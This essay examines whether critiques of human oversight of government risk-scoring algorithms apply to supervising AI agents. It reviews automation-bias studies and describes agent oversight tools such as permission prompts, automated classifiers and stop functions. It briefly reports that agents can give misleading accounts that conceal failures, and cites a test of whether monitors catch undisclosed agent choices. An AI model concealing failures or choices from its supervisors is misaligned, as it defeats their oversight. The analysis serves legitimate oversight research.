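# Does the false-assurance critique of human oversight apply to supervising frontier AI agents?

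## What is the false-assurance critique, and what does supervising an AI agent involve?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person monitors an AI system, approves or rejects what it does, or stops it. Governments rely on it heavily. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face important decisions that a machine makes alone. In Canada, a human must make the final decision when a federal agency uses an automated system likely to have large effects on people. Washington State lets public bodies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if someone does a "meaningful" review. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in its high-risk categories. Rules like these protect people only if the overseer can catch the machine's mistakes.

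The false-assurance critique is the argument that a human overseer usually can't supervise the system effectively. If so, requiring an overseer makes an unsafe system look safe and leaves an individual to take the blame when it fails. Critics developed the argument mainly for software that scores people, such as by estimating how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or whether a child is at risk at home. An AI agent, by contrast, is an AI model that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools that change files, accounts or other systems. Whether the critique also applies to agents depends on exactly what it claims and on what a person supervising an agent does.

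### Green's argument

The fullest version of the critique is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including the Canadian, Washington and European data protection rules above. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were guidance, and ten concerned contested risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare.

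Green defines oversight narrowly, as human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision. An example is a judge deciding whether to follow a score that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. This definition excludes public task forces and citizens' councils that govern algorithms. Green is therefore arguing that having one person look at one output is a poor way to control algorithms, not that people can't control them.

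Green found three approaches in the documents. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and many of these also let the affected person request a human review afterwards. Another fourteen emphasize human discretion. For example, the vendor of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, encourages staff to override the score when their professional judgment differs from it. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight, since a person can be present and do nothing. None of the seven defines the word precisely, but Green draws three requirements from them. The reviewer (the person who checks or approves what the system recommends) must have the competence and authority to overrule the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the recommendation.

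The first flaw is that people can't reliably do any of this. Rules restricting "solely" automated decisions change nothing where a human already makes the final decision, as is usual in courts and child welfare offices. Elsewhere, an agency can comply by adding someone who approves the output without examining it. The right to human review puts the burden on a person who has already been harmed and may not know the right exists. On discretion, Green reads the research on human use of algorithms as showing that people follow bad recommendations and overrule good ones. "Meaningful" oversight has the same problem, because reviewers with the authority to overrule may use it at the wrong moments, and an explanation can raise their trust in a wrong recommendation as easily as in a right one.

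Telling reviewers not to rely on the machine has to overcome automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little independent checking. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report on five studies for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias produces. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

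One of the five studies shows both. Eighty undergraduates did a simulated flight task, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were, and everything they needed was on the same screen. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, so a gauge might move into the red with no message. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

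The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it. So a machine can improve overall results despite automation bias, but its mistakes still tend to get through, and catching them is a reviewer's whole job. These were students in a simulation with little at stake, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. But Green cites later research in which experts showed the same bias and training reduced it without removing it.

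The second flaw Green identifies follows from the first. If reviewers can't catch the errors, a rule that requires reviewers gives everyone a reason to stop worrying about a system that is no safer than before. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when they sentence offenders. The court was uneasy about the tool's errors and biases, so it relied on judges' discretion and required a list of warnings alongside the score. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and has to be good enough to justify the change if it does. The court avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough by relying on the presence of a judge.

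The same rules also shift accountability from the vendors and the agency heads who chose a system to the front-line staff who operate it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a person in the officers' position a moral crumple zone, meaning someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

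The false comfort in this second flaw depends on reviewers failing, since comfort is justified where they succeed (except, as Green notes, when the system would be unjust even if it were accurate). But Green holds that the shift of blame would persist even with reliable reviewers, because people would still focus on the operator rather than on whoever decided to deploy the system. Good evidence that people can supervise AI agents would therefore answer most of his argument, but not the part about blame.

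He also doesn't want algorithms to run unsupervised. He proposes that an agency first justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with experimental evidence that people can oversee that particular system, and then win approval through public review. Until such evidence exists, the default assumption should be that oversight doesn't work. This assumption is empirical, so evidence about a new kind of machine could overturn it.

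### An agent at work

Unlike a risk score, which is a single number, an agent's output is a course of action. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own work and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs to ask a person something.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the model text containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command on the user's computer. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model for its next response.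 Because the harness runs the commands, not the model, a person can approve a command after the model requests it and before the harness runs it.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent that runs the same kind of loop, describes a small job in which the user types only one line, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file contains program code, probably for handling logins, judging by its name, and the tests are short programs that check whether that code behaves as it should. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads auth.ts and the test file, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again. This time they all pass, and the agent reports that it has fixed the bug.

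A person could have intervened in this job at several points. The earliest was plan approval, in which a person accepts or rejects the proposed work before it starts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a mode for this in which the agent can normally read files and run commands to explore but can't edit the source code until the user accepts its plan. For auth.ts, the plan might be two sentences on what is wrong with the login check and how to fix it. The user can rewrite the plan, send it back or accept it, and after accepting it can still choose to approve each edit by hand.

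Per-action approval means that a person must allow each action before it runs. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most edits and commands and shows a permission prompt, a message asking the person to allow or refuse that one action. The auth.ts job would bring up about three prompts, to run the tests, change the file and run the tests again. If the person refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal as if it were the tool's output. Anthropic notes that the agent then typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed, so the reviewer may soon have to judge another way of reaching the same goal.

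The user can also interrupt the agent. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the current action, while a typed correction waits until the running tool calls finish. Unlike responding to a permission prompt, interrupting depends on the user noticing a problem on their own.

Once the agent has finished, the user can compare the old auth.ts with the new one and rewind the edit if it is bad. Rewinding works because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it. Anthropic warns that the program cannot rewind actions on databases, deployed software or other remote systems. If the agent had changed live customer accounts instead of a file, the user might find the damage in a careful review afterwards but have no way to reverse it.

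Last, somebody can stop everything. A stop function is a technical and organisational means of halting an AI system in operation, and part of it can be automatic. A cap of two turns (a turn is one pass through the loop) would have ended the auth.ts job before the agent edited anything. A cap on spending also halts any subagents, the helper agents doing part of the main agent's work. This halt isn't instantaneous, because Claude Code compares spending with the cap only after each response from the model arrives, so the total can exceed the cap. An organisation running hundreds of agents also needs a way to stop all of them, because pressing Escape in one window doesn't stop the agents running elsewhere.

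Working developers use several of these openings. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at the authors' company, and found at least four kinds of oversight work. Developers set up controls before giving the agent a task, planned with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed what it had made. Because the sample is small and skilled, the study is better evidence of what supervision can involve than of what most users do.

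Green's definition fits some of these forms of supervision better than others. A judge with a risk score can intervene only at the moment of decision, and a person answering a permission prompt is in the same position. Plan approval comes close, although the reviewer judges a whole course of work. Rules set in advance and the power to halt the system are further from what Green criticized. The critique could be right about permission prompts but much weaker against the other forms.

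By late 2026, it is also common for no human to answer the permission prompt. New sessions of Claude Code in a terminal now start, by default, with an automated check in which a separate AI model reviews most of the agent's actions and blocks those it classes as risky. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the program goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Sending an action to a person instead of deciding it automatically is called escalation. The automated check changes how a reviewer could fail. A user who assumes that it would have flagged anything dangerous could make the omission error of the flight simulator, missing a dangerous action they were never asked to approve. Anthropic warns that the check doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

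### Speed, volume and capability

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the doubts about human oversight to AI agents. With older systems, they write, the overseer had a single output to check, such as a prediction or a score. An agent instead produces a mass of intermediate actions, faster than anyone can properly review them. This contrast includes two of the three differences that matter for the comparison, and it helps to consider them separately.

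One difference is speed. An agent that isn't waiting for permission keeps acting while the person supervising it reads, whereas a risk score stays the same however long a judge considers it. Speed therefore matters mostly for interrupting and stopping the agent. A permission prompt removes the problem by making the agent wait, but that uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

The number of actions to review would be a problem even if the agent worked slowly and waited at each prompt. The auth.ts job needed about three approvals, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user, and several subagents may be working in parallel. The supervisor also has to consider actions together, because some that look harmless individually can do damage in combination.

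The remaining difference is that an agent may be more capable than its reviewer, a problem the critique already touches on. Green, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay on the "ironies of automation", points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than the staff do, and then ask the staff to check the predictions. But a risk score is better only at one narrow estimate, and the judge knows the law and has the defendant in the room. An agent built on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, may be better than its reviewer at the entire job, including explaining what it did. A user who can't read the code in auth.ts must rely on a sentence from the agent and three passing tests, which cover only what their author thought to check.

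## What did studies of welfare, credit and criminal-justice algorithms find?

Someone who reviews a machine's recommendation can go wrong by accepting bad advice or by overriding good advice. These errors call for different conclusions, though critics of oversight rules often count them together. A reviewer who accepts bad advice has missed an error that the rule exists to catch. Overriding good advice adds an error that the machine alone would not have made, and if that happens often enough, the agency would do better with no reviewer. Researchers can't detect either failure from how often reviewers agree with a tool, because a reviewer who rejects half of its recommendations may be rejecting the good ones. The useful studies therefore have some standard for the right answer.

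### Lay people with risk scores

Green ran several of the main experiments himself, with Yiling Chen of Harvard. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or miss court if released before trial. About half also saw predictions from a statistical tool that Green and Chen had built from court records to resemble the ones American courts use. All the defendants had been released before trial, so the records showed the actual outcomes.

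Green and Chen scored every estimate as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 100% scores 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not, while an estimate of 50% scores 0.75 either way. People without the tool averaged 0.756, people with it averaged 0.786, and the tool alone averaged 0.807. The tool helped, but 64% of the people who saw its predictions scored worse than it did over their 25 defendants and would have done better to copy it, while 24% scored better than the tool.

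This is mostly evidence of people overriding good advice. Participants departed from the tool's prediction about 59% of the time, which tended to make them less accurate, and they did worse the more confident they felt. They also raised the tool's estimate more often for black defendants (30% of cases) than for white defendants (22%), apparently because they gave extra weight to facts such as prior arrests that the tool had already counted.

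Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) describes a larger experiment that also covered lending. In it, 1,156 people judged defendants and 732 estimated whether loan applicants would fail to repay. In both settings, people who saw the tool's prediction were again more accurate than people who didn't, but less accurate than the tool alone.

Green and Chen also checked whether people relied on the tool more when its predictions were better, which a reviewer has to do to catch errors. They tried five ways of presenting the prediction in each of the two settings, making ten combinations. People relied more on the better predictions in one of the ten. In three, all involving defendants, they relied more on the worse predictions, and in the other six, reliance was unrelated to prediction quality.

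These results have two limits besides the use of lay participants. First, the task left little room for skill. In the larger experiment's sample of defendants, 32% broke the terms of their release, so a participant who answered 30% every time, without reading any profiles, would have scored about 0.78. Participants who saw the tool's prediction scored 0.774, and even the tool scored only 0.803. Second, the participants had almost no information that the tool lacked. The loan profiles contained exactly the seven facts that the tool used, and the defendants' profiles added only race and gender. The experiments are good evidence that people can't tell a sound prediction from an unsound one by looking at it, but much weaker evidence about a professional who has other information.

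*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports a later experiment with 2,140 lay participants. The experiment separated people's estimates of risk from their decisions, which also have to take account of things like a defendant's liberty or a poor family's need for a home improvement loan. Seeing a risk score made people's estimates more accurate, but it also made them give risk more weight in their decisions, which cut government lending by 8.3% and widened the racial gap in pretrial detention by 1.9%. This problem is different from the two failures, and a right to override doesn't help with it, because the person isn't disagreeing with the tool and may not notice that their priorities have changed.

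Green and Chen point to similarities between their earlier results with laypeople and how judges use real risk scores, but they don't claim that judges would behave just like their participants. They also cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score made those judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a well-off one.

### Judges and police

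Real judges know more about a defendant than a short profile contains, and their decisions have consequences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) is the most detailed study of how they use risk scores. In 2002, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for drug, larceny and fraud offences, hoping to keep more low-risk people out of jail and prison. A probation officer or prosecutor calculated the score on a worksheet. If it fell below a cutoff meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter of defendants, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative such as probation. Judges could ignore the recommendation without giving a written explanation, because they would still be within the guidelines.

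Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with defendants just above it, who were alike except for the tick. Those with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation clearly influenced judges, yet fewer than half of the people who received it actually avoided jail or prison. (Many sentences come out of plea deals, so some of this discretion belongs to prosecutors.)

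The overall result disappointed supporters of risk scores. Other economists had earlier estimated from a simulation that using an algorithm for pretrial detention could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. In Virginia, the total number of nonviolent offenders sent to jail or prison didn't fall, because judges became harsher towards defendants who weren't recommended for leniency. The judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a recommendation against leniency. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

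Whether the judges were overriding good advice depends on what sentencing is for. They were especially lenient with young defendants, who tend to get high risk scores because youth is one of the best predictors of crime. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, on the view that young people are less to blame for what they do. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, following the tool in every case would have raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. The actual rise was 4 points. In the version of the study published in 2024, they interpret these departures as a sign that judges had other objectives. A judge who keeps a 19-year-old out of prison may understand the score but think that something else matters more.

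That defence doesn't cover everything the judges did. Among defendants without the tick, judges were about three percentage points less likely to spare a black defendant than a white one with a similar score and the same recommended sentence. Stevenson and Doleac also built their own prediction of reoffending to test whether judges were departing from the official score because they had noticed risks that it missed, and found no sign of this. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. Low-risk offenders got markedly less jail time when judges had the tool's recommendations, but judges still appeared to discriminate against black offenders.

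Bail offers a cleaner test of judges' overrides because the main question is a prediction about whether the defendant will commit a crime or fail to return to court. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to address this and applied them to bail decisions in one American city. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done. Most of these judges would have done as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

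This is the strongest evidence that people override good advice, because it comes from real judges deciding real cases with information the algorithm lacked. It is also hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim that people can't oversee algorithms, since one judge in ten could. But a law that lets every judge override the algorithm also lets the other nine do so. Some of those nine may have overridden it for reasons like the Virginia judges'. Stevenson and Doleac expect reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions too, even where the law's only stated purpose is prevention.

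Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to whether they believe it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a period in Kentucky when judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some bail cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision 30–40% more likely. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that this happened even though the algorithm's predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright's interpretation is that a recommendation makes the consequences of a mistake milder for judges, who can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime.

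The effects of Virginia's separate score for sex offenders fit the same interpretation. The score could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet after the state introduced it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they could cite a low score as a second opinion supporting a lenient sentence.

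Police usually make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice. Green cites a study of London officers who used live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as the matches actually were correct. They had not been instructed to follow the system, and checking its matches was part of their job.

### Professionals in lending and hiring

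The experiments with loan applicants used lay people, so they don't show whether professionals would do better. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions in test scenarios, with advice from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that discriminated.

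The reviewers followed the advice in only 55% of cases, which an auditor would have taken as a sign of independent judgment. But Gaudeul and colleagues found that they were no more likely to reject advice from the biased system than from the fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Centre's policy unit, adds that the fair system reduced gender bias without eliminating it, because participants brought their own prejudices to the decisions.

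Part of the explanation may be that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A recommendation to prefer one qualified applicant over another can look reasonable, and the bias may become visible only across hundreds of recommendations. The reviewers' aims also mattered. In interviews after the experiment, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some weren't looking for the errors the researchers wanted them to catch.

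The result is stronger evidence than the Mechanical Turk findings because the participants knew the work, but weaker than the bail study because no real applicant's job or loan depended on their decisions. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar result from a University of Washington hiring experiment with a different group. In that experiment, 528 Americans screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations, and their choices took on the recommendations' racial bias even when it was moderate.

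Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues that better systems could make this worse. As a system becomes more accurate, the person working with it has less reason to make an effort, so the person and system together may perform worse than the same person with a less accurate system. On this account, reviewers pay less attention as errors become rarer and harder to find.

HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, argues from a case study of loan approvals that human judgment is indispensable when an application is ambiguous. This is plausible, but human judgment helps only if loan officers can recognize the cases that need it, and Green and Chen's participants couldn't recognize the equivalent cases in their own task.

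### The Allegheny call screeners

The best evidence against the critique comes from child welfare, where staff in one American county overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green concedes this in half a sentence, but it deserves more attention.

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child welfare hotline. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The tool uses county records on the people involved, such as criminal history and past contact with child welfare services, to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. It also marks a case for mandatory investigation when it calculates an especially high risk that the county will have to remove a child from the home. A screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate one of those cases.

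Some time after the launch, it emerged that faulty database queries had returned zeros for some of the score's inputs, so screeners sometimes saw wrong scores. Researchers could not ethically have created these errors for an experiment, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) were able to study them in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They recalculated the scores that the tool should have shown and compared them with what the screeners saw and did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those where screeners had no choice about investigating.

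The screeners did best when the displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and to around 30% of the others. They investigated families who belonged in the mandatory group at about the same rate whatever score the tool displayed, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

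The outcomes of the investigations suggest that they were right to. Among the families investigated in that 11-to-15 band, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others. This comparison doesn't depend on treating the corrected score as the truth.

Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference between how screeners treated inflated scores and correct ones only near the top of the scale. Screeners investigated 66% of all the families the tool marked as mandatory to investigate, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken marks, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. Some of the wrongly marked families they investigated may have needed a visit anyway, since the call itself could have been alarming.

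The screeners resisted many of the tool's mistakes even though it influenced their decisions. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but it investigated different ones. Among families whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The screeners may not have noticed the mistakes, however. A screener who formed a view from the call and the family's records, then gave the score some weight, would produce the same pattern without suspecting that a particular score was wrong. Nobody seems to have spotted the fault from the scores alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of the success to the screeners' access to the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

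Those conditions explain much of the difference between Allegheny and the experiments. Green and Chen's participants had nothing to check a prediction against, while the screeners had the call and the files. The errors also differed in kind. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle find out the relevant fact, from forecasts of future behaviour, such as arrests, which nobody can look up in advance. Allegheny's tool made forecasts, but the fault was in its input data, so a screener could look up the family history that the tool had read as zero. Independent information can't be the full explanation, though, because the bail judges had plenty of it and most of them still overrode the algorithm badly.

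The study covers only one county, most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, and the researchers couldn't vary the conditions to find out which of them mattered. But it is about trained staff making real decisions with serious consequences, so it is much better evidence than the Mechanical Turk experiments of what public servants can do. Anyone making the critique has to accept that human review sometimes catches a machine's errors.

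### Why explanations and training did not reliably help

When people review a tool's predictions badly, the usual proposals are to explain the predictions and to train the people who use them. Green and Chen tested a version of each in their larger experiment. One group saw each prediction alongside the facts about the person that had notably raised or lowered it. Their estimates were no better than those of people who saw only the prediction. Among people judging loans, the group with explanations was the only one in the experiment to rely more on better predictions, but among people judging defendants, the group with explanations relied more on worse ones.

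Green also reviews a study in which explanations made people trust a tool's recommendations more, even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the tool worked. In another study, showing people how a model worked made them less able to detect and correct its errors. To catch a mistake, a reviewer needs a reason to doubt the tool's score. That reason is often information the tool didn't use, so an explanation of how the tool produced the score won't include it.

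Allegheny's tool gave no explanations. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing screeners the facts behind each score could have helped or hurt. Someone might have seen the false zeros and reported the fault, or screeners might have trusted the summary, stopped opening the original files and missed more of the errors.

As training, Green and Chen told one group after each estimate what the person had actually done. This made their predictions worse. In the pretrial setting, participants with the tool and this feedback scored 0.751, about the same as people without the tool. The feedback was always yes or no, because a defendant either broke the terms of release or didn't, and many participants moved their own estimates towards 0% or 100%, although hardly any of the cases justified such certainty. On the first defendant, 43% of the group matched the tool's prediction, compared with an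 average of 26% after that.

Instant feedback is a crude form of training. A fuller course might work better, though training alone hasn't eliminated automation bias. Experience may help more. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether screeners who joined after the tool's launch, and had never worked without a score, would have resisted the errors as well as their colleagues did. They can't tell from their data, but the question is a difficult one for any agency that intends to use a tool for decades.

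Some of the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that making reviewers answer for their decisions reduces automation bias. Judicial elections provide a natural test of this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants barely changed, so the pressure made judges follow the recommendations more often without making their use of the algorithm more effective.

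Giving people more control also has a drawback. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which human involvement made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. An agency that adds a reviewer to win acceptance for its system may therefore gain acceptance but make more errors.

Asking participants to make an estimate before seeing the tool's prediction, and then letting them revise it, did help in Green and Chen's experiment. The group that worked this way did best in both settings, with 0.782 against 0.774 for defendants and 0.813 against 0.802 for loans, and showed the least racial bias in how it used the advice. Its members also got better at making unaided estimates, apparently because they were learning from the tool. But the gains were small, and even this group relied on the tool no more when it was right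 than when it was wrong.

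## What would have to be alike for those findings to apply to agents?

None of the people in those studies supervised an AI agent, so applying the findings to agents is an extrapolation that could fail even if every study was sound. Statisticians and philosophers have worked on this kind of inference, often to decide whether a policy that worked in one place would work in another. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) defines "transportability" as a licence to transfer experimental findings from one population to another. The licence depends on assumptions about what the two populations have in common.

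For the findings to apply to agents, supervising an agent would have to share whatever made reviewers of risk scores fail. Other similarities aren't enough, however many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis like Earth, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but they don't show that a planet has what life needs. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, required a causal connection between the shared features and the one being inferred. Her requirement is arguably too strict for mathematics, but it suits a claim about why reviewers fail. A risk score and an agent's command both come from a computer and go to a person for approval, but those similarities alone prove little.

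*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) describes three levels at which two settings can differ. They may have the same causes in different amounts. A cause may have a stronger, weaker or even opposite effect, as when extra lessons help students in one place but harm them where classmates stigmatize anyone who needs them. Or a causal link may be missing, as when free bed nets don't reduce malaria because people use them for fishing. An agent that asks for fifty approvals an hour instead of five differs in amount. But the Virginia judges' reluctance to jail young offenders, which explained some of their departures from the risk score, has no counterpart when a developer reviews a change to auth.ts.

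How much has to be alike also depends on what we want to conclude. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, points out that inferring that something will have some effect in a new setting takes weaker assumptions than inferring how large the effect will be. We can fairly safely infer that people supervising agents will miss some errors. Inferring that nine in ten will do worse than the machine, as the bail judges did, would require knowing that their abilities, information and aims were similar to the judges'. The critique needs a conclusion between these two, that reviewers miss enough errors to make a rule relying on them falsely comforting.

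### What each premise depends on

The critique's premise that applies most easily to agents is that people check a machine too little when it is usually right, because this depends on human attention, which doesn't change when the machine does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but adds that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. So the tendency should carry over to agents, but a miss rate measured in a flight simulator should not. Inattention also can't explain everything in the older studies, such as the bail judges who overrode good advice.

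Another premise is that reviewers can't tell a sound output from an unsound one. Whether they can depends largely on what else they can look at. An agent's user could be as well placed to judge its output as the Allegheny call screeners or as badly placed as Green and Chen's participants. A developer can open the changed file and run the program, but may not know which of several hundred steps to check. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents can give misleading accounts of their own work, including reports that conceal failures. Even an attentive user can't review a choice they don't know the agent made. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find the consequential choices that an agent made during a long job but didn't point out to the user.

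Green's objection that agencies ask staff to check machines that outperform them depends on how able the staff are relative to the machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after receiving an AI system's input. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by about 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by about 0.54 standard deviations.

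One set of experiments in their sample shows the reversal. It used the same interface, participant pool and 73% accurate AI system for several tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

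Most of those experiments predate the current generation of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier sample. The overall pattern was the same. People did better with AI than without it, but where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. This is good evidence that the problem persists with newer AI, but weaker evidence about any particular use, because the results varied enormously between experiments.

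Average performance is also the wrong measure for some kinds of supervision. A reviewer who makes an agent's code slightly worse but stops it from deleting a customer database may be well worth having. The meta-analyses can't show how often that happens.

Other parts of the critique depend on features of public decisions. Green argues that oversight rules have no clear measure of success, because governments want officials to treat everyone consistently and to respond to individual circumstances. Evidence cannot determine the right balance between the two. A user who asks an agent to fix three failing tests has set a much clearer standard. This argument could still apply to an agent that sorts benefit claims, since the dispute is about the decision and not the technology. It could also apply when a private user gives an agent a vague instruction with conflicting aims.

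The premise about institutions depends on who chooses the system and who answers for its mistakes. Green gives the example of the Austrian employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise. When the public raised concerns, the service called it a "second opinion" that staff had to review. A company can do much the same with an agent and an employee who clicks "allow". A person who chose the agent for their own use has no employer to shift the blame onto them, though the vendor still could. Catch rates (the share of dangerous or faulty actions that a reviewer or an automated check stops) can't show whether this premise holds, because an organisation can shift blame onto a reviewer however good they are.

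### A risk score and an agent's action compared

Hesse set out analogies in two columns, one for each setting. The table below does the same and adds how each difference affects the supervisor's chances of success.

| Feature | Risk score | Agent's action | Effect on supervision of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice or execution | The tool advises and a person carries out the decision | The agent acts, either after approval or unless someone stops it | Worse: a missed error can take effect at once |
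| Amount to review | One case, usually with one score | A chain of steps, which may do harm only in combination | Mostly worse, although there are more points at which to intervene |
| Reviewer's position | An official judges a third party | A user often supervises their own delegate | Mixed: the user knows what they asked for but wants the job finished |
| Standard of correctness | People dispute it, or learn the outcome much later | Tests can often check at least part of the work | Better for faults that the tests expose |
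| Reversibility | A court can change its decision but can't give back time in jail | A user can restore saved files but often not live data or payments | Better in a contained environment, worse outside it |

The change from advice to execution also changes which kind of error matters most. A bad risk score does no harm until somebody acts on it, and an agent that needs permission is similar because a person must still approve the harmful action. Once the agent runs without prompts, it can do harm if nobody notices in time, so the supervisor's typical mistake becomes failing to catch a harmful action rather than approving one. Mitchell and colleagues make a related argument against the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise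 while keeping track of a plan in progress.

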